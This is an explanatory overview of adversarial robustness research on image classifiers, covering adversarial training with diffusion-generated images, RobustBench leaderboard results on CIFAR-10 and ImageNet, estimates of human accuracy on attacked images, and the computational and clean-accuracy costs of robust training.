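An attacker can directly exploit a generative model's errors when the model classifies or cleans images, but not when it only supplies training images, because it is then not part of the system under attack.

In 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10's own images reached 57.14% robust accuracy. In 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal and colleagues, reported 66.10% with the same architecture and 100 million generated images. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, reported 70.69% with 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. Image quality mattered more than quantity. On a smaller network, 20 million images from the newer model gave 67.31%, while 100 million of the older images had given 63.38%.

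Those networks also differed in other details of training. Wu, Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially trained the same vision transformer with different shares of generated images, changing nothing else, and tested each version with 40 steps of PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
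|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Adding generated images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 17 points and clean accuracy by about as much. Other architectures may gain less than the transformer tested, because transformers easily overfit small datasets.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this can go. They trained networks of many sizes and fitted the loss to

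L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. The formula implied that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they had. A network with 79 million parameters and more data then reached 71.59%, beating Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million parameters with the same training compute. Their largest run, with 300 million generated images, reached 73.71%.

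Some of these gains may not carry over to new photographs. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues report that the generated training images are very similar to the benchmark's test images, which could inflate the scores.

### The best results by late 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model, accepts adaptive attacks from other researchers, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. On CIFAR-10, adding the MeanSparse method to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA then lowered the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, so the unmodified network ranks first.

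The table gives results for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2025 result comes from a transformer that was larger and trained for much longer than the one in the comparison of generated images. The result is not on the leaderboard, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack.

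*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a randomised defence without adversarial training. The test used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 draws for each gradient. That is not enough to call it the new record, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan's voting defence and the purifier NADD both scored much higher under AutoAttack than under stronger attacks.

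On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. The top RobustBench entry there has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%, the highest robust accuracy of the three.

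Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible on CIFAR-10, because some permitted changes alter what people see in the image. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The fitted formula also levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data and compute.

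They judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a gap of 17 points remains. The study is small. Its attacks targeted the network, not the people, so it doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them.

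### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling the same method would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Unlike voting or purification, adversarial training adds no computation when the network classifies an image.

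Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are approximate because about half of the 186 models had no published figure for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. Training on generated images has narrowed the gap, but even the 2025 transformer reaches only 95.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

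The protection is also weaker against changes that training did not include, such as the slight bending of images in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing, which is possible because an attacker pushes the model towards wrong answers.

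Some robustness carries over to kinds of changes not used in training. The billion-parameter ImageNet network also improved on earlier results against L1 and L2 attacks, though it was trained only on L-infinity changes. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, further training on adversarial examples helped ResNet-50 networks cope with structural variations in images, but not with changes in colour.
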